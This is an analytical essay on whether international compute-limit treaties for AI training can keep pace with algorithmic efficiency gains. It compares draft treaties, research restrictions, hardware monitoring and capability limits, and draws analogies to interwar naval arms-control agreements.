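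A developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model's training compute figure does not include the compute that went into the larger one. Ho and colleagues excluded such models when they estimated the rate of algorithmic progress.

A complete count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, but its benefit can be out of proportion to what pretraining would suggest. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

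The same examples count against replacing compute with pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes this loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure for AI developers. Unlike a compute count, it reflects better pretraining algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that it is a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone. But Kaplan stresses that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

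### Does a compute limit slow algorithms too?

A shipyard could practise welding on a barge or a minesweeper, but AI researchers need compute to find better algorithms because they have to train models to test their ideas. Some improvements also show little benefit until someone tries them in a large training run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

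Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this dependence, in which L is research labour, human or AI, and R is the compute available for research:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

Progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, but speeds up by only 46 per cent if labour alone doubles. These figures rest on assumed exponents, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not depend on the exact equation. He argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, because the company would also have expanded its research compute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated AI's share at 80 per cent.

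A limit on the size of each training run would not reduce R much, since a company could still run thousands of smaller experiments. The limit would slow the search for algorithms mainly where researchers need a large run to show that an idea works. The treaties slowed progress in shipbuilding in a similar way, by reducing orders for new warships.

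## What do proposed compute agreements do about better algorithms?

Proposals for compute agreements include lowering the limit as algorithms improve, restricting the research behind the improvements, adding limits on hardware and later training, and limiting capability directly. None of these would work for long alone. Most depend on inspectors finding nearly every large group of AI chips, which gets harder as better algorithms let fewer chips do the same work.

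### A low limit that officials can change

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks, because Scher and colleagues think it could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has also published a fuller explanation of these numbers.

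The institute chose 10^24 mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake. The limit is slightly below the compute used for some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24. That leaves only a little room for better algorithms. The institute imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years later, and if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

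The lower figure, 10^22 operations, has a more practical basis. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform that many operations, so hobbyists would not exceed the limit by accident. Models of that size had also seemed harmless. Both figures are far below the thresholds in existing law. One reader of the institute's explanation pointed out that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations and California's SB 53 uses 10^26, and those laws regulate large models without banning them.

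The draft treaty's technical body would test models from the monitored range to see how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of compute. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Naval powers renegotiated their limits at conferences six to eight years apart, which was frequent enough when ships improved by 1 or 2 per cent a year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, officials would have to lower the ban's threshold to the draft's monitoring level of 10^22 in just over four years.

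Cuts on that scale would soon be unenforceable. The draft requires owners to keep any cluster of more than sixteen H100s in a monitored facility, on the reasoning that sixteen chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, the permitted cluster would have to shrink at the same rate, to a single chip after two and a half years. Another reader thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 operations, or about 27 hours on one H100, in which case a compute limit could not prevent it.

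A compute limit that nobody revises weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they become 243 times as efficient over five years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a compute limit alone would not pause progress. He recommends an agreement that ends after five years unless its members extend it or agree on conditions for relaxing it.

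### Would a compute limit slow the research too?

Officials would need to revise a limit less often if it also slowed the search for better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this against past research. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper.

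A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of the 36, as would a cap of eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight older chips. That is 1/250 of the level at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations to develop, though some needed many chips. Most of the nine were faster ways of doing the same calculations, so they would weaken a limit on hardware but not a limit on total operations.

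Barnett's count is rough. It leaves out failed experiments and later tests in large runs, so it understates how much compute developers used, but researchers under a cap would also have used it more carefully. It gives every innovation equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes produced most of the gain. Barnett also has an interest in the result, since he helped write the draft treaty, which restricts research as well as compute.

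His conclusion that caps alone would not dramatically slow progress still seems right, especially for a limit on single training runs, because he was testing a stricter cap on all the operations a researcher may use in a period. Caps might matter more in future. The compute for these experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that needed the least compute. If that growth continues, the typical experiment will need 10^24 operations by 2028.

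*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting research compute directly. Companies would log all their computing work and reduce the share used to make models more capable, from 66 to 20 per cent in one example. Under the formula Tadepalli assumed, a cut of that size would slow software progress by about 42 per cent if research labour stayed the same. The slowdown would last only until the company's total compute had grown 3.3-fold, when 20 per cent of it would equal the amount used for research before the cut.

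### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues describe restrictions on research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think their treaty would fail without them. Steady progress would at least give officials some warning, but a sudden advance might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone was worth about two years of progress, and they also worry that someone might find a different approach to AI that needs far less compute.

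The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. An international office would classify restricted work as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited, meaning nobody may fund, teach or publish it.

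Each government would set up an agency to tell researchers what is prohibited and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors from both countries would check the code before training began. Someone who discovered a better algorithm in secret could therefore not use it openly in a large run.

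The draft describes this as feasible because, by its estimate, the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The draft concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

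The closest precedents come from nuclear weapons. A 1946 American law made information about them secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But bomb-makers also needed uranium or plutonium, while an AI researcher can test many ideas on a few chips.

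It is also hard to define which research to restrict. *Article VIII*, a broader wording on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using AI, which would include much ordinary engineering. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think no definition can separate the useful cases exactly, and prefer to restrict too much rather than too little. They treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That makes sense for dividing up a company's compute, but a research ban that exempted such work would not have covered the development of the Transformer.

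In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that researchers could move to uncooperative countries, and that governments may refuse to let inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviewing people will achieve much less. He still thinks governments would need some restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.

No naval treaty banned research on welding or engines. Such a ban would also have restricted work on bridges and power stations, and lighter ships were never enough of a threat to justify that. A ban on AI research would be just as intrusive, but the argument for it is stronger because algorithms are improving much faster than shipbuilding did.

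### Limits on hardware and on later training

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four set compute limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four deal mainly with verification.

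| Proposal | Ban on training above (operations) | Licence or monitoring above (operations) | Ban on hardware above (operations per second) | Licence or monitoring of hardware above (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
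| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The compute thresholds for the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which equals more than six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. A range this wide suggests the drafters are guessing where the danger starts.

A limit on speed makes it slower to break the limit on total compute:

training time = operations needed / operations per second

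At Miotti's maximum speed, a run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years, even with every chip fully used. At Aguirre's, it would take about four months. But better algorithms weaken the limits on total operations and on speed together, because a model that needs a third of the operations also trains in a third of the time. Naval limits on gun calibre were more independent of tonnage limits, since welding could reduce a ship's weight but not increase the calibre of its guns.

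Scher and colleagues would also ban more than 10^23 operations of further training on any model that predates the treaty. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded their main limit, and anyone can download some of them. Without this rule, a developer could take one of those models and improve it with the newest methods. The Washington treaty similarly restricted changes to existing capital ships, allowing each up to 3,000 tons of extra protection. The AI rule does not cover better prompting, which can make an old model more useful without further training.

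Hardware limits work only if inspectors can find the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s from its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Sales records and informants would help, but perhaps a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips have no known owner.

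These sizes are a serious problem for a limit of 10^24. At the speed the draft assumes for sixteen chips, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in a little over a day, 1,000 in twelve days and 100 in about four months. Someone could therefore break the treaty with a hidden container, even without better algorithms. The institute admits that it probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen chips.

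### When might dangerous training fit on hidden hardware?

*The Closing Window* gives no date for this, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to sixtyfold a year. He thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Governments might not recognise the point of no return until they had passed it, so he advises them to start tracking chips now.

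A simple formula shows how much the date depends on the assumptions. If a dangerous model needs D operations today, an unmonitored cluster can perform U, and the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the two meet after

t = ln(D / U) / ln r years

The table takes U as 10^24, which is what sixteen H100s can do in two years.

| Operations needed today | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
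|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^27 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^28 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.2 years |

The 10^26 row is close to current practice, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less. backslashN calls that figure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The table may be too optimistic, because it assumes one permitted cluster. Developers are also learning to train a single model across many small sites, which would raise U.

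Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because governments cannot make researchers forget a method. Governments could in principle recover smuggled chips, although this would be difficult.

### Limiting capability directly

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, which would avoid the problem of better algorithms, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing it afterwards may be too late, because developers save many copies of a model during training and nobody has a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte each. A finished model can also run on a few chips, though training it may have taken 10,000 or more.

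Developers can forecast a large model's pretraining loss from smaller runs. Basing a treaty limit on that forecast would require knowing which loss corresponds to which dangerous ability. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The institute suggests that the forecasts might become reliable if a treaty stopped progress in both, so a research ban could make a capability limit easier to design.

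OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed an intermediate approach. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A developer can measure loss during a training run and stop before crossing a limit, but loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so it could not be the only measurement used.

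Finke mentions possible limits on models that can copy themselves, carry out serious cyberattacks or do much of today's intellectual work. He doubts that anyone can yet define these abilities without leaving developers a way around the definitions. The draft treaty uses capability tests as a supplement, letting officials examine partly trained models and pause a training run that looks dangerous.

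Naval negotiators had an easier task than negotiators of a compute agreement would. A designer chose the calibre of a ship's guns before building began, so a treaty could limit it in advance. If a navy broke the rule, it could scrap the ship, and nobody else would have a copy.

### Parity or prevention

The best remedy depends on whether governments want to keep rivals in balance or stop everyone from building a certain kind of AI.

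| Remedy | Closest naval practice | Keeping parity | Preventing a capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the compute limit | Periodic conferences | Seldom needed if methods spread | Essential, and soon hard to enforce |
| Restricting research | None | Unnecessary | Probably essential |
| Limiting hardware | Limits on the number of ships | Well suited | Works only while dangerous training needs many chips |
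| Limiting further training of old models | 3,000-ton allowance for old capital ships | Useful if one side has better old models | Needed, but does not cover prompting |
| Limiting capability | Limits on gun calibre | Useful if both sides accept the tests | Best in principle, not yet possible before training |
| Publishing better algorithms | Exchange of ship particulars from 1936 | Well suited | Harmful unless all large clusters are under watch |

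Shared algorithmic progress does little harm to parity because it strengthens both sides. A secret lead is much more dangerous than it was for navies. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that lead came entirely from better algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, it would be equivalent to having 1.9 times as much compute. A five-year lead in shipbuilding gave an advantage of only about 8 per cent in tonnage. Publishing new algorithms would remove a secret lead. According to backslashN, a proposal called Plan A would publish them, but the plan assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them.

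Publishing better algorithms would be a mistake under a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, since it would help anyone with hidden chips. Such a treaty needs a low compute limit, restrictions on research and close control of hardware, and even with all three it mainly delays superintelligence. The 1936 treaty left a gap between cruisers and capital ships that shipbuilders would have needed more than fifty years to close. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would close a gap of the same proportion in less than nine months.
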